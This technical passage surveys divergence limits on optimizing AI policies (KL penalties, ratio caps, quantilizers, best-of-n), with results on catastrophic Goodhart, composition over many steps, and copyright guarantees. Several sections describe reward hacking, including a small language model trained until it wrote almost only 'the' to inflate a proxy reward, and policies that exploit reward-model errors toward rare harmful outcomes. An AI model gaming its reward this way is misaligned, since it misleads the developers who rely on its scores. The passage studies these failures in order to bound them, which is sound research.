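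If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. As the divergence approaches zero, their average true value approaches the base policy's. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but does not show whether training would produce one.

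### Light-tailed errors

The opposite result holds if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true value of the best policy then rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. When the relevant exponential averages are finite, this follows from the exponential tilt, which multiplies each probability by e^(U/β) = e^(X/β) · e^(V/β). Because X and V are independent, the two factors separate, and V has the same distribution as if the designer had tilted the base by the true value alone. The error uses up some of the divergence, but the average of V still rises without limit.

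Similar results hold for a system that picks at random among outcomes with a proxy reward above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose the error and the true value are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value returns to its average under the base distribution as the threshold rises. This is because a very high proxy reward is then most likely to come from a huge error and an ordinary true value. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the average true value instead rises without limit. Heavy-tailed error is therefore a problem for other limits as well as KL. A ratio cap limits the resulting harm, but it does not ensure that optimization achieves anything.

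Independence matters as much as the tail. In one of their examples, the true value has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 if the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and unbiased at every true value, but strong selection finds the outcomes with large errors, and all of those have a true value of at most 1. (They give the limiting average as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, since selection still prefers the better outcomes within that range.)

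*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to best-of-n sampling when the true reward is bounded. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so its max-divergence is at most ln n and grows with n. The table shows how the average true reward changes as n grows.

| Error in the reward model | Average true reward as n grows |
|---|---|
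| Normal, independent of true reward | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent | Levels off between the base average and the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Eventually returns to the base average |
| Normal, with the largest variance at one level of true reward | Moves towards that level, which may be below the base average |

The last row shows that thin tails alone do not make a reward model safe. If the model's scores are most erratic for bad answers, those answers receive most of the highest scores. In simulations of this case, the average true reward fell below that of random selection, and in one failing case the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time.

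### Tests of reward models in 2024

Whether the theorems matter in practice depends partly on real reward models. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha, in three ways:

- They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and were consistent with either light or heavy tails.
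- They scored 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, of up to 133 tokens, with Starling. These scores also looked approximately normal. This is the more relevant test of Starling, because a language model is a more realistic base than random tokens.
- They ran the adversarial search for high-scoring text described earlier, because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. After 1,000 steps the best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text.

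All three results are consistent with light tails. The best sequence is also so unlikely under Llama that the exponential tilt could give it a probability of 1% only if the penalty weight β fell below about 0.0014. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed.

To see the failure itself, they added heavy-tailed errors by hand in a simulation. From up to 65,536 samples, they chose the one with the highest sum of a true value and an independent error. With normal errors, the chosen sample's true value kept rising as the number of samples grew. With log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, in five of six combinations it rose and then began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 samples.

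They also trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward was one reward model's score, treated as the true value, plus an error that grew steeply with the number of times the text contained the word "the". Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

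These tests are now out of date. They covered two reward models that were small even in 2024, and developers have since built larger ones and trained their systems on much longer tasks.

### Measurements from 2026

Recent studies, including the one by Zhang, Li and colleagues, also find that reward scores usually have thin upper tails on ordinary text. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the score distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

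The highest-scoring answers can be bad even when the scores have thin tails. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. A program can check these answers, so they could compare the scores of right and wrong ones. Right answers scored higher on average in every setting they tabulated, but the scores of wrong answers usually varied more. As the number of candidates grows, this larger variance matters more than the higher mean, and a wrong answer becomes more likely to have the top score.

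If both sets of scores are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one after roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

candidates, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. For the RAMO reward model on school mathematics problems, the means were −2.8 and −4 and the variances 0.49 and 1.4, which gives about 22 candidates. This can only be a rough guide, because it pools many problems and the real scores were skewed. In one group of cases where more candidates made the results worse, accuracy fell from 19% to 6%. A rule that estimated n* from the scores alone and stopped early limited the fall to 12%.

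Gui and colleagues found fewer failures. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, and checked whether the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a programming benchmark. In three of the six, picking the highest-scoring of several answers lowered accuracy from the start. With a Starling 7B reward model, the share of correct programs was 16.5 percentage points lower with 32 candidates than with one. The scores on Llama's text had looked normal, with no sign of a failure like this.

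They also compared ways of predicting such failures. The spread of the top scores was a poor predictor, because it does not show whether right or wrong answers produce those scores. A measure of the top-scoring answers' actual quality predicted the failures very well, and so did the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking pairs of answers.

Small changes to a reward model's input can also alter the tail. One model scored answers to mathematics problems reliably when given both question and answer. When it was given only the answer, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. When the question was masked but the usual chat format was kept, the decline was no longer statistically supported, so the change of format probably contributed to it.

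Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate the tail of the reward distribution separately for each prompt and use the estimate to choose how aggressively to select answers. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and "heavy-tailed" in their paper means that many answers score near the maximum, not that a few scores are enormous. They recommend aggressive selection when high scores are rare and caution when they are common. Their method beat fixed rules on several benchmarks, but it uses only the scores, so it cannot check whether the top answers are good.

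### When training would find the worst case

The figures at the start of this section are worst cases over every policy within a budget, and training does not pick policies at random. The policy that reaches the KL limit is an exponential tilt by an unusual reward, which gives a bonus to the harmful event and treats all other outcomes alike. The bonus must be about 12.4 times the penalty weight β for the one-in-a-million event and about 25.4 times β for the one-in-a-trillion event. KL training therefore moves toward the worst case if the reward model overrates a harmful event by enough and rewards little else.

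How far the optimum shifts toward rare outcomes depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Suppose the reward is normally distributed under the base. With a KL budget of 2.30 nats, the tilt raises the average reward by 2.15 standard deviations, to a level that the base exceeds in about 1.6% of runs. The tilt gives the highest-scoring millionth of the base's outcomes a probability of about 0.5%. If all of those outcomes are harmful, this probability is far below the worst case of 20% but about 460 times what the ratio cap allows.

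With a heavy-tailed reward, no best policy exists, because the designer can always gain more reward from rarer outcomes, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues say that KL might shrink towards zero, but they think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow, which might let the true value grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed target. In their informal model, an AI system can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once the proxy reward is large, the system gains more reward by exploiting larger errors and letting quality fall to reduce KL.

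Defenders of KL can reply that training can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it. If a training run samples ten million answers from policies close to the base, the chance that a one-in-a-trillion event appears is about one in 100,000. A reward large enough to change the policy after a few samples should also stand out to developers in the training records.

This reply is weaker if training can reach an exploit gradually. The Pythia model did not need to sample a whole page of "the" by chance, because each extra "the" earned a little more reward. A more capable system might also work out how to raise its score without sampling the exploit first. And a one-in-a-million event would appear about ten times in ten million samples, which may be enough for training to reinforce it.

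In experiments, KL penalties often fail in a more ordinary way, with quality declining as training goes on. Gao and colleagues found this in earlier work, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that true reward rose steadily under a KL penalty only while the policy stayed close to its starting point. A method that kept the policy to answers on which the reward model is reliable avoided over-optimization at larger KL distances. None of these studies reports a trained policy that behaves normally in most runs and commits an extreme act in a few, so that worst case remains a theoretical possibility.

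### Evidence that could settle the matter

Settling the dispute would require comparing reward scores with true quality among the very highest-scoring answers. Tasks with checkable answers make this possible, but they score each answer only as right or wrong, so they don't show how large a harm could be. To estimate that, developers would need data on how severe accidents would be under the base, including accidents that have not happened yet.

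The sample size limits what any such evidence can show. Gui and colleagues prove that changing the true quality of the top fraction δ of answers changes the average result of best-of-n by at most n · δ times the range of the reward. A defect in the top millionth is therefore almost undetectable with 32 candidates, and no finite sample of answers can show that the curve will keep rising when n exceeds the sample size. In one of their simulations, the errors followed a Student-t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks nearly normal except far out in the tail. The true reward kept rising up to 512 candidates, although the theory proves that it must eventually fall back.

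Sampling from the base policy can support a useful guarantee against rare harm for any policy within a ratio cap, but it is much less informative under a KL limit. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 independent samples from the base policy and finds no harm. The base rate of harm is then below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A ratio cap of ln 10, which makes no outcome more than 10 times as likely as under the base policy, keeps the optimized policy's rate of harm below 0.3%. A KL budget of the same size allows 36%. With a million clean samples, these limits fall to 0.003% and 22%. Under a KL limit, the developer therefore also needs evidence about which events too rare to sample get high reward. An adversarial search can look for such events but cannot prove that none exist.

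## Whether the limits hold over many steps and many uses

So far the bounds have covered a single draw from the policy, such as one answer or one decision. The guarantee over a whole task or a year of use depends on how the small budgets for each step combine, which privacy researchers call composition.

### How each limit adds up

Suppose a system takes T steps, and each step may depend on the history before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its log-ratio is the sum of the steps' log-ratios:

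ln( P(x₁ … x_T) / Q(x₁ … x_T) ) = Σ ln( P(x_t | history) / Q(x_t | history) ).

If no step's log-ratio can exceed ε, the sum cannot exceed Tε, so ratio caps add in the worst case.

Averaging both sides over P gives the chain rule for KL divergence, which states that the KL divergence of the sequence is the sum of the steps' expected KL divergences, with expectations taken over the histories that the policy produces. A budget of k nats at every step therefore limits the total over T steps to at most Tk. A budget on the total allows large departures from the base after rare histories. If an agent departs by 100 nats, but only after a history that occurs once in a thousand runs, it uses only 0.1 nats of the budget.

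Rényi budgets of the same order also add. Mironov proves this for two steps. Let the first outcome x have a budget of k₁ and the second outcome y a budget of k₂ after every possible x. The sum that defines the Rényi divergence of the pair splits into

Σ_x P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α) · [ Σ_y P(y|x)^α Q(y|x)^(1−α) ].

The bracket is at most e^((α−1)k₂) for every x, and the remaining sum is at most e^((α−1)k₁). Their product is at most e^((α−1)(k₁+k₂)), so the pair's divergence is at most k₁ + k₂. Repeating the argument extends this bound to any number of steps.

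At 0.1 nats a step, 100 steps give a total of 10 nats under each limit. By the event bounds, a harm with a base rate of one in a million can then reach a probability of 0.022 under the max-divergence limit, 0.15 under the order-2 Rényi limit and 0.77 under the KL limit.

### The saving in differential privacy

Adding the caps for each step is often too pessimistic, because a run rarely reaches the largest ratio at every step. In an example from Steinke (2022), *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, a publisher releases many counts, each with Laplace noise, and one person's record raises every count by 1. With 100 counts, each with a cap of 0.1 nats, the combined ratio can reach e^10, but only if all 100 noise values are positive, which has probability 2^(−100).

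A privacy guarantee keeps each log-ratio between −ε and ε. Steinke shows that its mean is then at most ε²/2 and its variance at most ε². Over T independent steps, the total has a mean of at most Tε²/2 and a standard deviation of at most ε√T. For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 nats, these limits are 0.5 and 1 nats, so the largest possible total, 10 nats, would be at least 9.5 standard deviations above the mean.

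The advanced composition theorem turns this into a guarantee. For any δ above zero, T steps with privacy budget ε satisfy an approximate cap with allowance δ and

ε_total = ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The theorem also covers steps that an analyst chooses after seeing earlier results. Bun and Steinke reach a tighter figure through zero-concentrated privacy. Each step has ρ = ε²/2, the values of ρ add, and converting the sum back to an approximate cap gives

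ε_total = Tε²/2 + ε√(2T ln(1/δ)).

The table compares the results for 100 steps with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Total (nats) | Largest factor for any event |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 10.00 | 22,026 |
| Advanced composition | 6.31 | 549 |
| Zero-concentrated route | 5.76 | 316 |

The last two factors come with the additive allowance of one in a million. Any allowances on the individual steps add to it, so 100 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶ apiece add a total of 10⁻⁴.

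The zero-concentrated route gives a tighter limit than simple addition only when there are many small steps. With 10 steps of 0.1 nats, it gives a limit of 1.71 nats, while simple addition gives 1 nat. With 100 steps of 1 nat, it gives 102.6 nats, while simple addition gives 100.

### Why repeated quantilizing gets no saving

The saving depends on a lower limit on the log-ratio as well as an upper one. Let Z be the log-ratio of one step under P. Averaging e^(−Z), which equals Q/P, over P gives the base probability of everything the policy might do. With a privacy guarantee, the policy can do everything the base can, so this average is exactly 1. The function e^(−z) is convex, so between −ε and ε it lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints:

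e^(−z) ≤ cosh ε − (z/ε) · sinh ε.

Averaging both sides and rearranging gives

E[Z] ≤ ε · (cosh ε − 1)/sinh ε = ε · tanh(ε/2) ≤ ε²/2.

For ε = 0.1, the mean log-ratio is at most 0.005 nats, a twentieth of the cap. The policy can make some outcomes more likely only by making others less likely, and it must still produce those others fairly often, so their negative log-ratios lower the mean.

A quantilizer that keeps a fraction q of the base never takes the actions it drops, so its log-ratio is always ln(1/q) and never negative. The average of e^(−Z) is then q instead of 1, and the proof above fails. After T steps the log-ratio is T · ln(1/q) in every run, so simple addition is exact. Steinke points out that addition is exact when each step's log-ratio always takes its largest value, which cannot happen under a privacy guarantee.

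The allowance δ does not help either. Let E be the set of all sequences that the quantilizer can produce. Then P(E) = 1 and Q(E) = q^T, so an approximate cap must satisfy 1 ≤ e^(ε_total) · q^T + δ, which means

ε_total ≥ T · ln(1/q) + ln(1−δ).

With q = e^(−0.1), about 0.905, 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total is at least 9.999999 nats, which is still a factor of about 22,000. The factor is 316 for a private algorithm with the same upper limit at each step.

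For example, suppose a purchasing agent's base policy imitates a careful buyer who consults a manager at 9.5% of steps. Consulting gets the lowest utility estimates because it is treated as wasted time, so a quantilizer that drops the lowest-scoring 9.5% of actions never consults anyone. At each step, no action is more than 1.105 times as likely as under the base policy. But over 100 steps, the quantilizer goes without a consultation in every run, compared with about one run in 22,000 under the base policy.

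A cap of 0.1 nats in both directions would force the agent to consult the manager in at least 8.6% of steps, and a run without consultation could be at most 2.7 times as likely as under the base policy. But the cap would also keep every harmful behavior of the base policy at 90% or more of its usual rate, and training may be meant to remove those behaviors.

The exponential tilt gets the saving without an extra rule if the reward is bounded. If each step's reward has a range of R, the tilt's log-ratio lies between −R/β and R/β. With R/β = 0.1, an agent that samples from the exact tilt at each of 100 steps stays within the factor of 316, apart from the allowance.

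Another option is to keep the one-sided cap ε and add a KL budget of μ nats at every step. For every z up to ε,

z² ≤ C · (e^(−z) − 1 + z), where C = ε²/(e^(−ε) − 1 + ε).

Averaging gives E[Z²] ≤ Cμ, where Cμ is roughly 2μ when ε is small, so the log-ratio cannot vary much even without a lower limit. With ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.005, a standard tail bound limits the total log-ratio over 100 steps to about 6.3 nats at δ = 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 540. But a quantilizer within this KL limit can drop only 0.5% of the base's behaviour at each step, so the smaller total requires much weaker optimization.

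### A budget for each step or for the whole run

A designer can cap each token or action separately, or cap the whole trajectory and let the policy depart from the base more at some steps than at others. If a total of 7 nats is divided equally over a 1,000-token answer, each token can become at most 0.7% more likely. When a proof depends on one unusual move that the base makes once in a thousand attempts, a 7-nat cap on the whole answer lets the policy make that move every time, while the equal per-token caps do not.

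A cap on the whole run also lets an agent use all 7 nats on one destructive command with a base rate of one in a thousand, and so issue it in every run. Equal caps on each step prevent this, but over 1,000 steps they still allow a total of 7 nats for a harm that builds up gradually.

A designer can keep the log-ratio of every run at or below k by tracking s, the log-ratio of the run so far, and capping the log-ratio of the next step at k − s. When the policy takes an action that it has made less likely, s falls and the cap on the next step rises, but with a quantilizer s never falls.

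*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) keeps a similar running total using KL divergence. It aims to keep a strong language model that may have memorized copyrighted books close to a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it uses the distribution closest to the strong model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, so the total over T tokens never exceeds T times the allowance per token. The method also deducts from the budget at the start if parts of the prompt are much more probable under the strong model than under the safe one, which is a sign of memorization.

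They compared this schedule with a fixed budget for each token and with a lump sum that lets the strong model write freely until the budget runs out. Carrying over unused budget gave the best trade-off between copying and quality. They also found that copying tends to begin early in a continuation, which may explain why the lump sum did worse.

The theoretical guarantee is weak at most of the budgets tested, which ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token over 200 tokens. Suppose the safe model would write a particular 200-token passage with probability e^(−600), or 3 nats per token. If the budgets are in nats, the KL event bound limits the probability of copying that passage to about 3.5% at the smallest budget, but at 3 nats or more per token it allows copying every time. The evidence that the looser budgets work is therefore the measured drop in copying.

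Long runs also make it harder to estimate harm from recorded data. With a cap of ε at each step, the weight on a recorded run of T steps can reach e^(Tε). Deshmukh and colleagues face this problem when they estimate how much a new policy would improve on the current one. The exact formula multiplies the probability ratios of all the steps, and its variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they multiply only the few most recent ratios and accept some bias. On four standard control tasks, including more steps added variance without a matching gain.

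### Harm within one use and harm across uses

Small budgets do not always compound over many uses. Suppose a model answers a million separate prompts a day under a max-divergence cap of ln 10 per answer, and the base model would give a harmful answer to one prompt in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is the sum of their probabilities, so it rises from one a day to at most ten. The increase is at most tenfold however many prompts the model answers.

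Compounding matters when it takes several uses to cause a harm. If a user collects a dangerous set of instructions in 20 pieces, each from a separate answer, a cap that lets each piece become at most 10 times as likely allows the full set to become up to 10^20 times as likely.

Privacy researchers therefore treat the total budget as a resource that runs out. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for companies that train many models on the same stream of personal data. Unlike a processor, which is free again when a job ends, privacy budget can't be recovered once a model has used it. The system divides the stream into blocks, for instance by day, and gives each block its own budget. Keeping every block within its limit protects the whole stream. The system retires a block when its budget is used up, but new data comes with new budget, so training can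 continue.

The equivalent for AI systems would be to share a budget among all uses that could contribute to the same harm. But then the designer would have to know which uses could combine, and one attraction of a ratio cap was that it didn't require anyone to identify the harm in advance.

### References that move

Divergence can also accumulate during training. Algorithms such as PPO limit each update relative to the current policy instead of a fixed base, so the policy can drift far from where it started even if every update stays within its limit.

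If each update has a max-divergence cap, the total max-divergence from the starting model is at most the sum of the caps. Because max-divergence is the log of a ratio, the ratios themselves multiply. For example, if each update can make any outcome up to 10% more likely, 100 updates can make it up to about 13,800 times as likely.

The KL divergence from the original base can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences from each update. Suppose each update to the insulin pump from the earlier example moves the centre of its doses by a tenth of a standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.005 nats from the previous version. After 100 updates in the same direction, the centre has moved ten standard deviations and the KL divergence from the original base is 50 nats, a hundred times the sum for the individual updates. Bun and Steinke prove a general version for groups of people in a dataset.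 If changing one record causes a privacy loss of at most ρ, changing n records causes a loss of at most n²ρ, and Gaussian noise reaches this limit.

That result requires a limit at every Rényi order. With a KL limit alone, the probability of a rare event can rise even faster. The next table shows the probability of an event with a base rate of one in a million over six updates. Each update makes the event as likely as a KL limit of 0.05 nats from the previous policy allows.

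| Update | Probability of the event | KL from previous policy | KL from original base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 4.61 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 6.74 |

The updates add up to only 0.3 nats, but the final policy is 6.74 nats from the base. Six updates, each with a ratio cap of 0.05 nats, would have made the event at most 1.35 times as likely. Thousands of such updates could still move a policy far from the base, so under either limit the designer also has to measure the distance from the original base. The same problem arises between model generations if developers use each new model as the trusted base for the next.

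### Copyright as a worked case

Near access-freeness, the copyright standard described earlier (Vyas et al.), limits a model's divergence from the safe model separately for each prompt.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so they split the data into two halves, with each protected work in only one of them. They train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂, and one of the two is safe for any given work. The combined model gives each answer y a probability of

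p(y) = min( q₁(y), q₂(y) ) / Z.

The combined model gives each answer y probability min(q₁(y), q₂(y))/Z, so no answer is more than 1/Z times as likely as under either original model. Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between q₁ and q₂. For example, if each model recites a different memorized work half the time and the two behave identically otherwise, the combined model recites neither work. Z is then 1/2, so no answer is more than twice as likely as under either original model.

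The limits on single tokens add up over a long text, but the text remains unlikely if its probability under the safe model falls faster than the combined limit grows. In an experiment with two models of 350 million parameters each, the average ratio cap was about 0.16 nats per token, and the average entropy was about 2.2 nats per token. If these averages held at every token, the combined model could be up to e^16 times as likely as the safe model to write a given 100-token passage. But the safe model's probability of writing it would be about e^(−224), so the combined model's probability would be at most about e^(−208).

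Vyas and colleagues call this a crude interpretation, and the averages are least reliable for memorized text. A study by He and colleagues measured the KL divergence between their strong and safe models at each token and found the largest values most often in continuations of copyrighted books.

### Copying within the limit

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen uses two constructions to prove that a model can meet this standard and still let a user copy protected works word for word.

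The first uses many prompts. The safe model answers every prompt with random bits, so it contains no protected work. The other model treats a prompt as a position in its training data and answers with the bits stored there. An 8-bit answer has a probability of 1/256 under the safe model and 1 under the other, so the max-divergence is 8 bits, or 5.5 nats, for each prompt. A user who asks for successive positions recovers a 1,000-character poem, at 8 bits per character, in 1,000 prompts. Like a quantilizer, this model has the same log-ratio in every run, so the total grows by the full 5.5 nats per prompt.

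A smaller budget only slows the copying down. With a cap of 0.1 nats, the model can answer with a single bit that is correct 55% of the time. Each answer supplies about 0.0055 nats of evidence on average, because this log-ratio is bounded above and below. If the user repeats each question and takes the majority answer, a standard bound shows that about 2,500 repetitions per bit, or 20 million prompts in total, recover the whole poem with at least 99% probability.

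The second construction needs only one prompt. Copyright protects a work's expression but not its ideas, so a user may freely describe those ideas to a model. Suppose the training algorithm adds a lookup table that returns a stored work whenever a prompt matches a description of its ideas. When Vyas and colleagues' method splits the data, the work goes into one half, say the first. Given the description, q₁ returns the work with certainty, while q₂ gives it a tiny positive probability. The minimum of the two is positive only for that work, and dividing by Z raises its probability to 1. A prompt that describes a rhyming book of advice on life's setbacks could therefore return the full text of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*, if the description matches no other work in the data.

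This does not contradict the theorem for the combined model, because the theorem's limit depends on the prompt. Here q₁ and q₂ almost never agree, so Z is very small and the ratio 1/Z is very large. A fixed budget for all prompts would rule out this construction, but the first construction works under any fixed budget.

Both constructions are artificial, so they show that the definition is too weak but not that ordinary models behave this way. Aloni Cohen also discusses an experiment on image models by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who repeated a prompt many times and kept the image most similar to a target work. This raised the chance of copying from 0.4% to 13.6% with the image's original caption, and from 8.5% to 77.4% with optimized prompts. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi changed the filtering algorithm, so the theorem does not directly cover their version, but Cohen considers the results strong evidence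 of weaknesses in the original.

### The clean-room definition

The proposed replacement applies to what a user finally produces after any number of prompts. It is named after the clean rooms that companies use in reverse engineering, where a team builds a product from a description without seeing the original.

The definition of a clean training algorithm uses a counterfactual world in which the developer removed one protected work, and everything derived from it, before training. A user is β-blameless if, whichever work is removed, the user has probability at most β in that world of producing something substantially similar to the removed work or to any protected work that the data never included. A training algorithm is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has probability at most κ of copying any protected work in the real world. The definition covers users who ask many questions and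 users who already know a work's ideas, so under mild assumptions it excludes lookup tables like the one above.

Aloni Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if no protected work has more than one item in the training data that derives from it. With a privacy budget of ε and allowance δ, the result holds for

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ,

where N is the number of protected works from which the training data derive. The number of prompts does not appear in the formula. The privacy limit applies to the trained model itself, and all later prompting only processes that model further, which cannot increase the divergence. Near access-freeness, by contrast, limits each answer and leaves the model free to store its entire training set.

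The guarantee's conditions are hard to meet. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. (The paper gives about 10⁻⁶, but its formula implies the lower figure.) Aloni Cohen thinks developers could prepare suitable data for fine-tuning, with tens of thousands of items, but sees no hope of doing so for training a large model from scratch. Nobody, including the user, can check whether the user is blameless.

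## What each limit costs in useful optimization

A limit on divergence restricts useful optimization along with harm. If a KL budget and a ratio cap must give the same protection against a rare harm, the ratio cap allows far more reward. KL divergence has a reputation as the less restrictive limit because a KL budget allows more reward than a ratio cap of the same size.

### Reward gained at the same budget

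Suppose reward under the base policy is normally distributed. A policy's gain is how far its average reward exceeds the base policy's, in standard deviations of reward under the base policy.

Under a KL limit, the best policy is the exponential tilt. Tilting a normal curve moves its centre without changing its width. Two such curves with centres μ standard deviations apart have a KL divergence of μ²/2, so a limit of k nats allows a gain of √(2k) standard deviations.

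Under a ratio cap, the best policy is the quantilizer, as proved earlier. Its average reward is the mean reward over the top fraction q = e^(−k) of the base. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the general formula, which reduces to φ(z)/q for a normal reward, where z is the level that reward under the base exceeds with probability q, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

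The table also includes best-of-n sampling, which draws n outcomes from the base and keeps the one with the highest reward, and the best policy under a Rényi budget of order 2.

| Policy | Gain at ln 10 (2.30 nats) | Gain at ln 100 (4.61 nats) |
|---|---|---|
| KL optimum | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Rényi optimum, order 2 | 1.87 | 2.75 |
| Quantilizer (top 10%, top 1%) | 1.75 | 2.67 |
| Best-of-n (n = 10, n = 100) | 1.54 | 2.51 |

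The KL optimum gains at least as much as the quantilizer for any reward distribution, because every policy within a ratio cap is also within a KL budget of the same size. Both quantities are risk measures in finance. The mean of the worst fraction q of losses is the conditional value-at-risk, and the highest average loss within a KL budget of ln(1/q) is the entropic value-at-risk. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) places them in that order, between the average and the maximum. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) defines the corresponding measures for Rényi budgets.

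The size of KL's advantage depends on the tail of the reward distribution. The next table compares three distributions at a budget of ln 10.

| Reward under the base | KL optimum | Top-tenth quantilizer | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| Normal | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| Exponential | 3.89 | 2.30 | 1.93 |

Researchers often judge a policy by its win rate, the chance that its answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the base. The uniform row covers this case, because maximizing the win rate is the same as maximizing the average rank of the reward, and ranks are uniformly distributed. At ln 10 nats, the best possible win rate is 95% under a ratio cap, only 1.3 percentage points below the 96.3% possible under a KL budget. Best-of-10 reaches 90.9%.

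With a normal or exponential reward, the KL optimum gains reward by shifting probability to outcomes that the base very rarely produces. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the reward's tails under the base are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can gain more than √(2σ² · KL), however it is trained. If the tails are heavier, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence, so larger gains are possible. Gao and colleagues had already found in experiments that proxy reward grows with the square root of KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a limit of the same form for the true reward.

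### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n can return an outcome x only if x appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · Q(x). So best-of-n makes no outcome more than n times as likely as it is under the base Q. This holds for any rule that selects one of the draws.

The KL divergence is smaller than ln n. Rank the outcomes by reward and let u be the fraction of the base that scores lower. Under the base, u is uniform between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n, u is the largest of n uniform draws, which has density n·u^(n−1). The log-ratio is therefore ln n + (n−1) · ln u. The average of ln u under best-of-n is −1/n, so

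KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 10, the KL divergence is 1.40 nats. Mroueh's formulas give a Rényi divergence of 1.66 nats at order 2 and 2.06 at order 10, and it approaches ln 10 (about 2.30 nats) as the order grows.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and one answer has the higher reward. As n grows, best-of-n gives the better answer more often, but the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws rarely include the same answer twice, as with long texts.

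The ranking of policies depends on which divergence the designer holds fixed. With max-divergence capped at ln 10, the top-tenth quantilizer gains 1.75 and best-of-10 gains 1.54. But best-of-10 has a KL divergence of only 1.40 nats. At that KL, a quantilizer has to keep the top 24.6% of the base and gains 1.28, while the KL optimum gains 1.67. According to Beirami and colleagues, researchers usually plot reward or win rate against KL, and best-of-n does very well on such plots, often better than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. No policy can gain more reward than the exact KL optimum at the same KL, so best-of-n probably beats the trained policies because they fall short of that optimum. Best-of-n also looks better than a quantilizer on these plots, although the quantilizer gains more at the same max-divergence.

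A developer can come close to the quantilizer by drawing more samples and choosing at random among the top m of n. This makes no outcome more than n/m times as likely as under the base. Choosing from the top 10 of 100 draws has the same cap of 10 as best-of-10, but it raises the gain from 1.54 to about 1.73 and takes ten times as many samples.

Large caps are also limited by the amount of sampling they require, since best-of-n needs about e^k draws for a cap of k nats. Beirami and colleagues report that choosing the best continuation after each block of text, instead of once at the end, generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth of the draws. However, the probability ratios multiply over blocks, so choosing the better of two continuations for each of ten blocks can make a text 1,024 times as likely.

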